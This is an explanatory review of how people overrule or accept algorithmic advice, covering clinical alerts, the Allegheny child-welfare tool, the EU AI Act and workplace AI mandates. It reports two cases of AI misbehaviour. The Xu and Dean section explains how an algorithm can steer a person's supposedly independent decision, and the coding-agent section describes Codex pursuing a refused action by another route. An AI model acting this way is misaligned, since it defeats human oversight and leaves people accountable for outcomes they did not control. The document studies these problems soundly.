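*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, counts the warfarin trial as a success for prescribing but not for patients. Most of the other studies also found better prescribing, but few measured patients' health and most were of poor quality. All four studies of passive alerts, which require no response, reported a benefit. None of the four was randomised, but they suggest that an alert can sometimes change prescribing without interrupting the doctor.

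Clinicians sometimes accept alerts they cannot dismiss, known as hard stops. TechTarget's report on a systematic review of hard stops mentions two studies in which clinicians received them well, one of which linked this to how rarely the alerts appeared. The reviewers still urged hospitals to check hard stops for possible harm and to involve users in designing them.

People who cannot refuse a system's demands may work around them. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* describes workarounds as routines that users adopt when they feel that a system constrains their work, such as bypassing a step it imposes. In the warfarin trial, a clinician could have got past the alert by falsely claiming that the antibiotic was for *Pneumocystis*. Clinicians gave that reason for only seven alerts, so few can have misused it. The risk may be greater elsewhere. Blijleven, Hoxha and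 Jaspers (2022), in *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems*, find that workarounds frequently endanger patients even when they seem helpful at first. False reasons also make the hospital's data less reliable, because they look like compliance.

### AI advice that clinicians must read but may reject

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tried two versions of an AI tool that reviews clinicians' notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used the first version, which gave advice only on request, in about 60% of visits. The second version checks every visit, so clinicians no longer choose whether to use it. For serious concerns it shows a red alert, which the clinician has to acknowledge but need not follow.

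Penda gave this version to a random half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran unseen in the background. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians, and told each of them how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of such visits fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest. Compliance therefore rose a good deal without a hard stop, though comparing clinicians with their colleagues put some pressure on them to comply.

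Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had it. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

In a second trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts from 2025. The experts rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They therefore refused advice that the experts had not faulted in at least 190 cases, even if the refusals included all 42 cases of advice they had faulted. The experts considered the clinician's decision about the advice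 justified in only 28% of cases. However, a clinician who has seen the patient may know things that are not in the notes.

Better advice did not clearly improve patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result favoured the tool, but this could easily be due to chance.

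Doctors are better at telling good advice from bad when the bad advice is extreme and they have time to think. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had 38 intensive-care doctors treat six simulated patients each, with drug doses recommended by a supposed AI system that the researchers had scripted. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if the system were about to give the drugs automatically. At that ratio of about 2.9, stopping recommendations improves accuracy only if the system is right less than 74% of the time, because above that level doctors would stop more safe recommendations than unsafe ones. However, stopping a safe dose may do little harm if the doctor then chooses another safe one, whereas the unsafe doses were far too high or too low.

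The more accurate a system is, the more often refusing its advice is a mistake. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, when clinicians initially disagreed with the AI, their final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted its answer and 31.7% of those where they rejected it. In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026), doctors disagreed with 15.7% of the alerts they answered about patients at high risk of dying. Keeping only the alerts they agreed with predicted deaths about as well as setting a stricter alert threshold.

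### Compliance and trust

Nearly all of these studies measured compliance, not trust, and a hard stop can force compliance from a doctor who distrusts the computer.

Korom and colleagues surveyed clinicians about quality and satisfaction, not trust. All 36 respondents with the AI tool said it improved the quality of their care, but more than a third of the clinicians with the tool did not answer.

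*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* examines trust directly through interviews with cardiologists and patients about a heart-disease system they might use in future. Several in both groups thought clinicians should check the system's results and overrule them when necessary. Patients said their trust depended on the model's validity, the clinician's experience, and whether the clinician kept oversight. A clinician's ability to overrule the system may therefore affect patients' trust, even though patients will never operate it. But interviews about a future system cannot show whether a hard stop would lower anyone's trust.

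### The price of removing refusal

If the warfarin alert changed what patients received in the same proportion as it changed responses to alerts, it kept about 23 of the 52 patients from receiving both drugs. That is one delayed or missed treatment for every six patients spared. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm, because no one had checked how many patients who received both drugs went on to bleed.

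The trade-off can be written as a simple condition. Replacing a soft stop with a hard stop reduces harm if

qmH > (1 − q)wD

where q is the share of alerts that are right, m is the share of right alerts that doctors would otherwise dismiss, and w is the share of wrong alerts that would delay treatment if they became blocks. H is the average harm from ignoring a right alert, and D is the average harm from a delay. The condition assumes that a hard stop always works when the alert is right.

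Suppose that w is 10%. If only 7.3% of alerts are right and doctors would dismiss 70% of those, a hard stop is worthwhile only if ignoring a right alert does at least 1.8 times as much harm as a delay. If 96% are right and doctors would dismiss 20% of those, a hard stop is worthwhile unless a delay does at least 48 times as much harm as ignoring a right alert. Hospitals could therefore justify hard stops for a few very accurate alerts about serious dangers, but not for the many alerts that doctors now dismiss. Even a very accurate alert may not justify a hard stop if H, the harm from ignoring a right alert, is small, as it perhaps was for much of the sound advice at Penda.

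Giving clinicians a quick way to override the block lowers w. Clinicians could call a phone number or claim an exemption to get past the warfarin alert, but four patients still went without a drug they needed.

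## Overruling an algorithm in child welfare, and the law on human oversight

Workers on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can disagree with a computer's risk score, but when the score is very high they need a supervisor's approval to do so. This rule is stricter than a soft stop but looser than a hard stop. A wrong decision may leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless investigation.

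### A score with a supervisor's check

When a teacher or relative reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to screen the report in (send it for investigation) or screen it out. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given workers a risk score to consider alongside the call.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version. One statistical model estimated the chance that a child would end up living outside the home, and another estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. Both used county records on the family, including earlier welfare cases, criminal history and mental health treatment. Software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score for any child in the report.

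The tool marked a report as a "mandatory screen-in" if any child scored 18 or more for placement outside the home. The worker could still screen it out if a supervisor agreed. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) cites an early study in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of these flags.

### The fault as a test

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the software had miscalculated some scores because database queries sometimes returned zero instead of a family's real history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low and a few were too high.

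De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to test whether workers followed wrong scores as readily as right ones. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score on the worker's screen and the worker's decision. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, such as those alleging sexual abuse, and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

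| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Should have had the flag, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Should have had the flag, after the tool's launch | 71% |
| Showed the flag, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Showed the flag by mistake | 57% |
| Showed a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Showed a score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers compensated best for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they were about twice as likely to screen in a report if its true score was higher. Reports that should have had the flag went to investigation at about the same rate whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

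The investigations suggest that many of these decisions were sound. Among screened-in reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score was lower than it should have been, and to 15% of the others. The county says investigators never see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families who were screened out, so the number of children the workers missed is unknown.

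### Spotting errors or making up their own minds

The workers had information that the faulty calculation lacked. They heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's data system, which still held the correct records. They had also learned to judge reports without a score. By contrast, Sele and Chugunova's participants had only the facts their model used, and they failed to single out the model's large errors.

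This access to the records also makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose two families each have a displayed score of 12. One score is correct, but the other should be 18, because the software counted five earlier reports as zero. A worker who reads the records will see those five reports and probably send the second family for investigation, even if she has never looked at the score. Her decisions would then match the correct score more closely than the displayed one, even though she hadn't noticed an error.

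Workers screened in more of the highest-risk reports after the tool's launch, so they did not ignore it altogether, though the need for a supervisor's approval may account for much of that increase. The fault therefore gives good evidence that workers did not follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they could tell when it was wrong.

The errors were not random either. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a re-analysis with the same main title, could partly predict them from the features of a case. Reports with a score that was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being screened in, compared with reports that had the same true score and no error. If workers had only corrected for the error, the odds should have been about equal. The affected families were probably at greater risk than even their correct scores suggested, which would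 make the workers look better at correcting errors than they were.

There is less evidence about false alarms. Workers screened out 43% of the reports that showed the flag by mistake, compared with 34% of all flagged reports. But the re-analysis includes only 41 mistaken flags, so the 95% margin of error on the 43% is about 15 points either way, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

However, the re-analysis also found that workers screened in these 41 reports more often than similar reports without a flag, and that the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither difference met the paper's strict threshold for significance, but Fogliato and colleagues see a hint of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. If so, the approval requirement may have discouraged workers from correcting the errors it applied to.

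By the override arithmetic set out earlier, someone who overrules 43% of wrong flags and 34% of right ones brings decisions closer to the correct score only if fewer than about 56% of the flags are right. Wrong flags were rare here, so the overrides mostly moved decisions away from what a working tool would have recommended. But agreement with the tool was not the goal, because a correct score measures long-term risk, and a worker may have good reason not to investigate a high-scoring family over a teenager's truancy.

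Overruling the tool also affected which families the county investigated. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers with the tool screened in 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports, a gap of nine points. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest scores, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. The gap was also nine points before the tool existed, so in this analysis the tool left it unchanged. The county cites other research as evidence that the tool narrowed racial gaps.

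### Agreeing with a tool they distrusted

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied what workers thought of the tool, which the records of decisions do not show. They spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call workers and four supervisors, after the county had used the tool for about five years. Most knew little about how it worked, and many distrusted it. One call worker compared using it to religious faith, and a supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 when she ran the tool again with no apparent change in the data.

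The observations support the idea that workers corrected scores using information the tool lacked. In one case, the score seemed high because of a father's record, but the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, separated parents kept reporting each other during a dispute. The tool mainly counted these reports, so each one could raise the score, but workers asked why they had been made.

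Even so, some workers agreed with the tool against their own judgement. They knew that at monthly meetings analysts discussed how often staff overrode the flag, and they believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides. Workers also had to explain each override in writing, which the designers had meant to prompt reflection but the workers found tedious. Those who used the explanations to criticise the tool said managers replied by defending the score. Workers thought they now disagreed with the tool less often than they used to.

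So a rise in agreement may reflect resignation rather than trust. Workers could still formally overrule the score, but doing so meant extra work and risked a manager's disapproval. The data on the fault come from 2016 and 2017, and workers who had since grown used to the tool might correct its errors less readily.

Workers' accounts of how the score affected their decisions were not always reliable. One said that the score had never changed her recommendation. The researchers then watched her decide to screen a report out, but screen it in after seeing a score that was high, though below the level that triggered the flag. Some workers valued the tool when they were unsure, and one hoped it would offset her biases about things like a dirty house.

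The county had deliberately told workers little about the model so that they could not tailor the data they entered to get the score they wanted. Workers experimented anyway, for example by running the tool with and without a relative to see how the score changed. One worker who thought a score would be unfairly high was careful not to list too many allegations. If people cannot easily reject an output, they may try to influence it through the inputs instead.

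### The tool today

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes the tool as part of the county's screening process. Later versions of the tool stopped predicting repeat reports and predict only removal from the home.

The default decisions have changed too. By 2024, a score of 18 to 20 put a report under a "high-risk protocol" if any child in the household was under 16, and the software preselected an investigation. A score of 12 or lower put it under a "low-risk protocol" if every child was at least seven, and the software preselected screening out. Under both protocols, the worker sees the protocol's name instead of the score. Supervisors can change either default, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says they regularly do.

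During the fault, workers did best when a score was too low, and they screened in around 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores. If a similar fault happened today, the low-risk default could preselect the wrong answer for some such reports, and someone would have to overrule it.

### What Article 14 requires, and when

European law relies on the same safeguard as Allegheny County, a person who can overrule the machine. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help to select job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

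- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse the output"
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

These powers let a person refuse, override or switch off a system, but Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. The exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

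Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not apply to Allegheny County, but the county's experience shows why those conditions matter. Its workers formally had the authority to override the tool, but they had little training in how it worked and felt that managers were counting their overrides.

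As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that the amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and law enforcement, to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers most of the duties in the chapter that contains Article 14.

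### Green's objection to human oversight

Article 14 is based on the assumption that people who can overrule a system will do so when they should. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world and concluded that this assumption lacks support. Some of the documents restrict fully automated decisions, as the EU's data protection law does. Others require a person to make the final decision, as Canada's federal government does for high-risk systems. Still others require "meaningful" human review, as Washington State does for some uses of facial recognition. Ten of the documents concerned risk scores in criminal justice or the Allegheny tool.

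Green reads most of the research as suggesting that people cannot reliably do what human oversight policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because a government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who is often a junior employee.

False assurance could do harm by leading an agency to choose a worse tool. Suppose one tool is wrong in 5% of cases and a cheaper one in 10%, and the agency picks the cheaper one because a member of staff will check its results. If she catches 40% of the errors, 6% of cases still end in a mistake, compared with 5% for the better tool with no one checking it. The error rate would be higher still if she also changed some correct results to wrong ones.

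Human discretion can also introduce unfairness. Fogliato and colleagues describe research by Albright, which found that judges making bail decisions overruled low or moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

In Allegheny County, workers investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low. This partly answers Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably, but does not refute it, because people can succeed sometimes without being reliable. The evidence comes from one agency with experienced staff, and it is weak for families whose scores were wrongly high. Still, it suggests that oversight can work when people have information the algorithm lacks.

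Kawakami and colleagues give a related reason to be cautious about laboratory results. In many experiments on AI advice, the algorithm has all the information the person has, and often more. Such experiments may underestimate the judgment of people who can learn more by talking to a caller or visiting a patient. Their results are more informative about jobs in which the person and the algorithm have the same information.

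An override also lets an official respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw when the system was built. Green accepts that discretion matters for this reason and does not want to leave decisions to algorithms alone, but he objects that governments treat the presence of a person as proof of safety.

He would replace that presumption with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

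Such evidence is hard to get. De-Arteaga and colleagues could test real decisions only because the software had failed, and they point out that deliberately showing workers wrong scores in live cases would be unethical. An agency could instead test workers on closed cases with altered scores, although they may behave differently when no child is at risk. The agency would still learn more from an imperfect test than from a rule that only gives someone the power to object.

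### Steering a person who has the final say

Green worries that people will fail to correct a flawed algorithm. In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) prove that if an algorithm can predict how someone will adjust its recommendations, it can often choose a recommendation that leads that person to the decision its designers want.

In their example, a loan manager is too cautious about good applicants. The algorithm estimates that an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, or odds of 4 to 1. The manager habitually acts on the square root of the odds, so he treats the applicant as a 2 to 1 prospect, with a 67% chance of repaying. If the algorithm has learned this habit, it can report odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. The manager takes the square root as usual and arrives at 4 to 1, or 80%. The algorithm has then determined the outcome, even though the manager used his own judgement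 and had the final say.

In general, let f(x) be the decision the designers want in case x, and let g(n, x′) be the decision the person makes after seeing recommendation n and the facts x′ that she takes into account. The algorithm can control the decision if there is some n for which

g(n, x′) = f(x)

Recommendations cannot control a manager's decisions if none would move her far enough. If she never treats a certain kind of applicant as better than a 60% prospect, no recommendation will get her to treat one as an 80% prospect. Recommendations also fail if she ignores them altogether, unless she would have made the desired decision anyway.

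Under Xu and Dean's assumptions, the algorithm can learn the person's habits without misleading anyone, using decisions made after honest recommendations. In the loan example, its data would need to include applicants who looked the same to the manager but received different scores.

Steering becomes harder once the person knows about it. Suppose a manager wants to be more generous than her company and always doubles the odds of repayment that the algorithm reports. For an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying, the algorithm reports 33%, and she arrives at 50%. If she works this out, she can quadruple the odds instead and get back to the 67% she prefers. The algorithm can then report 20%, which brings her back to 50%. As the two keep adjusting, she learns less and less from the recommendations.

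Xu and Dean also analyse what happens when the algorithm accounts for the person's response and she accounts for its strategy. The algorithm then gives only a range that contains the true value, such as 40% to 60%, and the person makes the decision she prefers for that range. The more the algorithm's objective differs from hers, the less information it gives. In the extreme case, it gives the same recommendation for everyone. A person who knows about the manipulation therefore regains some control but gets less precise advice.

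These results are mathematical and do not show that any real system steers its users in this way. They also assume that the algorithm has all the information the person has, which was not true in Allegheny County. An algorithm that lacked the information that a father was in jail could not accurately predict how a call worker would respond to its score. Where the assumption holds, a right to overrule gives little protection to someone who does not know that the recommendation has already been adjusted for her likely objections. Xu and Dean warn that the designers could then get the decisions they want while the person remains accountable for them.

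## Employees' freedom to overrule or avoid workplace algorithms

In most jobs the employer, not the law, decides whether staff must use a system and whether they may overrule it. Employees then have to consider what their managers will think of them as well as how good the system is. They may overrule an algorithm they trust in order to look competent, or keep using one they distrust to avoid a fine.

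### Voluntary and mandatory use

Research on technology acceptance, which tries to explain why people take up new systems at work, distinguished between voluntary and mandatory use well before the current wave of AI. In *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model*, Venkatesh and Davis (2000) followed 156 people at four organisations, each introducing a different system, two of them voluntary and two mandatory. They surveyed employees before the system arrived, one month after and three months after.

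Venkatesh and Davis added social influences to the model of usefulness and ease of use that Richardson later applied to F-16 pilots. One was the subjective norm, a person's belief that people who matter to her think she should use the system. This belief directly affected people's intention to use a system mainly where use was mandatory. Where use was voluntary, it could still affect intention indirectly, by changing how useful people thought the system was. The extended model accounted for 34% to 52% of the variation in intentions. However, the four workplaces had different systems and staff, so other differences between them may partly explain why the norm's effect differed between voluntary and mandatory use.

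If people intend to use a system because their boss expects it, their use reveals little about their trust. A mandate adds a cost of refusing, F, to Gao and Lee's comparison of trust T with self-confidence SC, so a person uses the system whenever

T − SC + F > 0

The more pressure an employee is under to use a system, the less her use of it reveals about whether she trusts it. Suppose that 60 out of 100 employees trust a new system. When use is voluntary, 48 of those 60 use it, as do 8 of the 40 who distrust it. A manager who sees someone using it can then be about 86% sure that the person trusts it. If use becomes compulsory and everyone complies, the manager can be only 60% sure, because users now include all 40 employees who distrust the system.

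### Merchants who could overrule a stocking tool

Employers often let staff overrule an algorithm because staff may have information that the algorithm lacks. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested whether this raised profits at a car parts retailer. A data-driven tool recommended products to remove from particular stores. Merchants, the employees who decide what the stores stock, could overrule it and keep selling a product.

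The experiment covered about 4,400 products and 2,800 stores. For each product, the retailer followed the tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen 15% of the stores and the merchant's decision in the rest. The comparison therefore measures the financial value of the merchants' discretion, but not how having discretion affected their trust in the tool, because the same merchants were overruling the tool in some stores and not in others.

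The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones. This is probably because a new product has little sales history for the tool to use, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need the part.

In a supplementary analysis, letting merchants decide gained about 3.8 times as much on a growing product as it lost on a mature one, and about 2.5 times as much as it lost on a declining one. The overrides lost money overall because only a small minority of products were growing, between 6% and 15% by a rough calculation from the same figures. The retailer could have kept most of the benefit by letting merchants overrule the tool only on newer products.

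A later field experiment at a US car parts chain had a better overall result. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that Kesavan and colleagues (2025) found an average profit increase of 4.92% when people could adjust the forecasts that went into a stocking algorithm. The benefit was again greater for products with less historical data. Adjusting an input may do less damage than reversing a decision, because the employee adds what she knows and leaves the rest of the calculation alone. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this is only one possible explanation.

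The same introduction describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) that suggest why overrides often go wrong. People tended to give the algorithm's forecast a fixed weight, whether or not they knew something it had missed. For example, a merchant might always average her own forecast with the tool's. If the tool forecasts sales of 100 but she knows that a promotion will raise them to 200, she forecasts 150, which is too low. If she has only a hunch that sales will be 140, she forecasts 120 when the tool's 100 was right. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used helped them judge when to depart from it.

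### Overruling an algorithm to look skilled

Employees may also overrule an algorithm that they know is better than they are. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows mathematically how this can happen when a manager judges employees partly by whether they agree with the algorithm.

Suppose a strong forecaster is right 62% of the time, a weak one 55% and the algorithm 60%. Each employee knows which kind of forecaster they are, but the manager doesn't. The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the employee's forecast and, later, the outcome. The employees care only about seeming skilled.

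The company would do best if the strong forecaster always used her own judgement and the weak one always copied the algorithm, which would give an average accuracy of 61%. But then the manager would know that anyone who disagreed with the algorithm was the strong forecaster. Someone who agreed with it would look weak even if the forecast was right, because the manager would put the chance that this was the strong forecaster at 0.62/1.62, or 38%.

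The weak forecaster therefore gains by disagreeing with the algorithm too. The more often he does so, the weaker disagreement becomes as evidence of skill, until he has nothing to gain by disagreeing more. With these numbers, he follows the algorithm in only about 1.5% of the cases where its forecast differs from his. Average accuracy is then 58.54%, which is worse than the algorithm alone and barely better than the 58.5% the two forecasters would average without it.

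Nobody in this example distrusts the algorithm, so more trust would not make the weak forecaster use it more. He would use a more accurate algorithm more, because overruling it would be wrong more often and do more harm to his reputation. The company could also hide the algorithm's forecasts from the manager, but Weitzner points out that whoever maintains the algorithm will want to see them. Real employees care about getting the answer right as well as about their reputations, and they are less sure of their own ability than the weak forecaster is, so they would probably overrule a good algorithm much less often than he does.

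### When an evaluator can see who relied on AI

A randomised experiment supports the idea that reputation affects reliance. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to categorise 50 blurred images each, and analysed data from 449 of them. For each image, the freelancers chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck", and then saw the answer of an AI system that they knew was right 85% of the time. If the two answers differed, they could keep their own or switch to the AI's.

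The freelancers knew that a human resources specialist would rate them and that the ratings would affect who was invited back at double the pay. The specialist would see how accurate each freelancer was and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the freelancers that the specialist would judge how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI, so they had no obvious reason to hide their use of it.

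| | Evaluator saw accuracy only | Evaluator also saw AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Answers switched to the AI's | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The falls in switching and final accuracy were both statistically significant. Freelancers whose AI use was visible did not become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog simulated overruling the AI at random in 14% of the cases where the other freelancers had followed it, accuracy fell by about the same amount. Freelancers were randomly assigned to the two groups, so both groups should have trusted the AI about equally. The difference in reliance therefore came from whether their AI use was visible.

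Afterwards, the freelancers chose a quality for Almog to praise in public feedback on their work. Confidence in their own judgement was the choice of 12% of those whose feedback would not mention their AI use, and 26% of those who expected it to say whether they had used the AI more than average. Almog had warned the second group that future employers might worry about heavy reliance on AI, which may have encouraged that choice.

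Telling freelancers that the specialist already knew about their good track record made no difference. Their fears also had some basis. When Almog paid returning freelancers to predict how accurate others would be, they predicted lower accuracy for people who used AI. Three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered the predictions slightly more than one wrong answer did. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people followed the AI less when others could see their choices, even though no money depended on what those others thought.

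Being watched can also have the opposite effect, as it did among call workers in Allegheny County who felt pressure not to override the risk score. In both cases, people seem to have done what they thought would look good to their evaluator.

### A monthly quota of AI queries

Some employers now measure AI use to encourage it. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that some require staff to spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms or use a certain number of tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure usage.

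The most detailed evidence on requiring employees to use AI comes from a large medical-device company in China. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed every query that about 5,000 of its employees sent to an internal AI assistant over ten months. The company launched the assistant in March 2025, but only 14.8% of the employees tried it in the first month. From April, the company required each employee to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once got a warning, and those who kept missing it faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay.

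By the end of June, 59% of employees had used the assistant at least once, so about two in five had not sent a single query three months after its use became compulsory. The mandate probably caused much of the increase in use, but it began everywhere at once, so Gong and colleagues could not compare these employees with similar ones who had no quota.

Those who did use the assistant seem to have been trying to reach the target number of queries. Many left their queries until the end of the month, and 31% of all queries were either exact repeats or unrelated to work. The share of queries made only to reach the target could be higher, since employees could also reword old questions or ask work questions whose answers they did not need.

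In July, after complaints that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters lowered the target to 100.

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who hit the target exactly | 12% | 11% |
| Active users who exceeded it by more than 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeats or unrelated to work | 31% | 18% |

Headquarters announced the change in a memo, which some branches treated as binding and others as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched in July, eight switched later, and fifteen kept the old target until at least the end of the year. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The branches were not randomly assigned to a target, but their AI use had followed similar trends before the change.

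Lowering the target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month, and 90% of the drop was in repeated or off-topic queries. Useful queries fell by fewer than three, which could easily be due to chance. Employees who had tried the assistant before it became compulsory also sent fewer queries under the lower target, so the original target had apparently led even willing users to send unnecessary queries.

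Monthly sales rose by 7% among the sales staff, the only employees whose individual results Gong and colleagues could see. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13%. Saved time alone can hardly explain a gain of that size. If a pointless query takes two minutes, sending 26 fewer saves less than an hour a month. Employees may also have used the assistant better, or had fewer interruptions at the end of the month, when they had been rushing to meet the quota.

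Every branch still had a quota, so the results do not show what would happen if the company made the assistant voluntary again. Gong and colleagues also did not measure whether employees trusted the assistant. An employee who sent exactly 200 queries might have found it excellent or useless.

### Careless use and concealment

Most evidence from other workplaces on the quality of AI-assisted work comes from surveys. Much of it concerns "workslop", which the preprint *Workslop* describes as mainly AI-generated work that seems to complete a task but lacks substance. In a survey of 1,150 American desk workers cited in Business Report's *The rise of ‘workslop’*, 41% said they had received such work and more than half admitted sending it. The researchers blame pressure from organisations more than lazy employees. In a global survey described by Lockey and Gillespie (2025) in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating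 unnecessary extra work*, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

These figures do not separate people who had to use AI from people who chose to, so they can't show that mandates cause careless work. Accepting output unchecked is not clear evidence of trust either, because an employee with a quota to meet may not have time to read a summary before sending it on.

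Using AI can damage a manager's trust in an employee, according to experimental research led by Samuel Meyers and described in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026). Supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI but without judging the report's quality. Employees who had not used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had. According to Tangermann, this happened even in workplaces that encouraged AI use. Employees may therefore be penalized whether they use AI or avoid it.

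One option for employees is to use AI and hide it. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), which studies how professionals manage the impression they make when they use AI, finds that they resisted letting it obscure who they were but freely let it obscure how much of the work they had done themselves. It argues that if rules require disclosure, people will write statements that satisfy the rule and continue the concealment.

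Concealment also makes surveys of AI use less reliable. Almog cites research by Ling and colleagues (2025) in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake. Usage logs avoid that problem, but employees can inflate them with unnecessary queries to meet a quota.

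## Approving and interrupting AI coding agents

Researchers can learn more about trust from usage logs that also record refusals, as the logs of AI coding agents do. A coding agent is a language model that can act on a programmer's computer. The programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or needs an answer, or until the programmer stops it.

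### Refusing an action and stopping a run

Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is one of the most popular agents. In early 2026, it still asked for approval before every file edit and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users could also let it act without asking and interrupt it if something went wrong.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session in which a programmer asked an agent to update a README, the file that introduces a project. The agent began running installation commands instead. The programmer interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

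If an agent asks permission, the programmer can refuse the first installation command before it runs. With automatic approval, she can only stop the run once she notices the mistake, when some of the software may already be on her machine. Asking permission is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and automatic approval is level 6 or higher.

Refusing one command doesn't stop an agent from trying to do the same thing another way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). One had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the user couldn't tell whether its new approach stayed within the limits they had set. The 12 experienced users interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) found the existing ways of correcting an agent too coarse.

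### How use changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

In the first row, "new users" means those with fewer than 50 sessions, and in the second, those with around 10. The 40% figure is for users with about 750 sessions.

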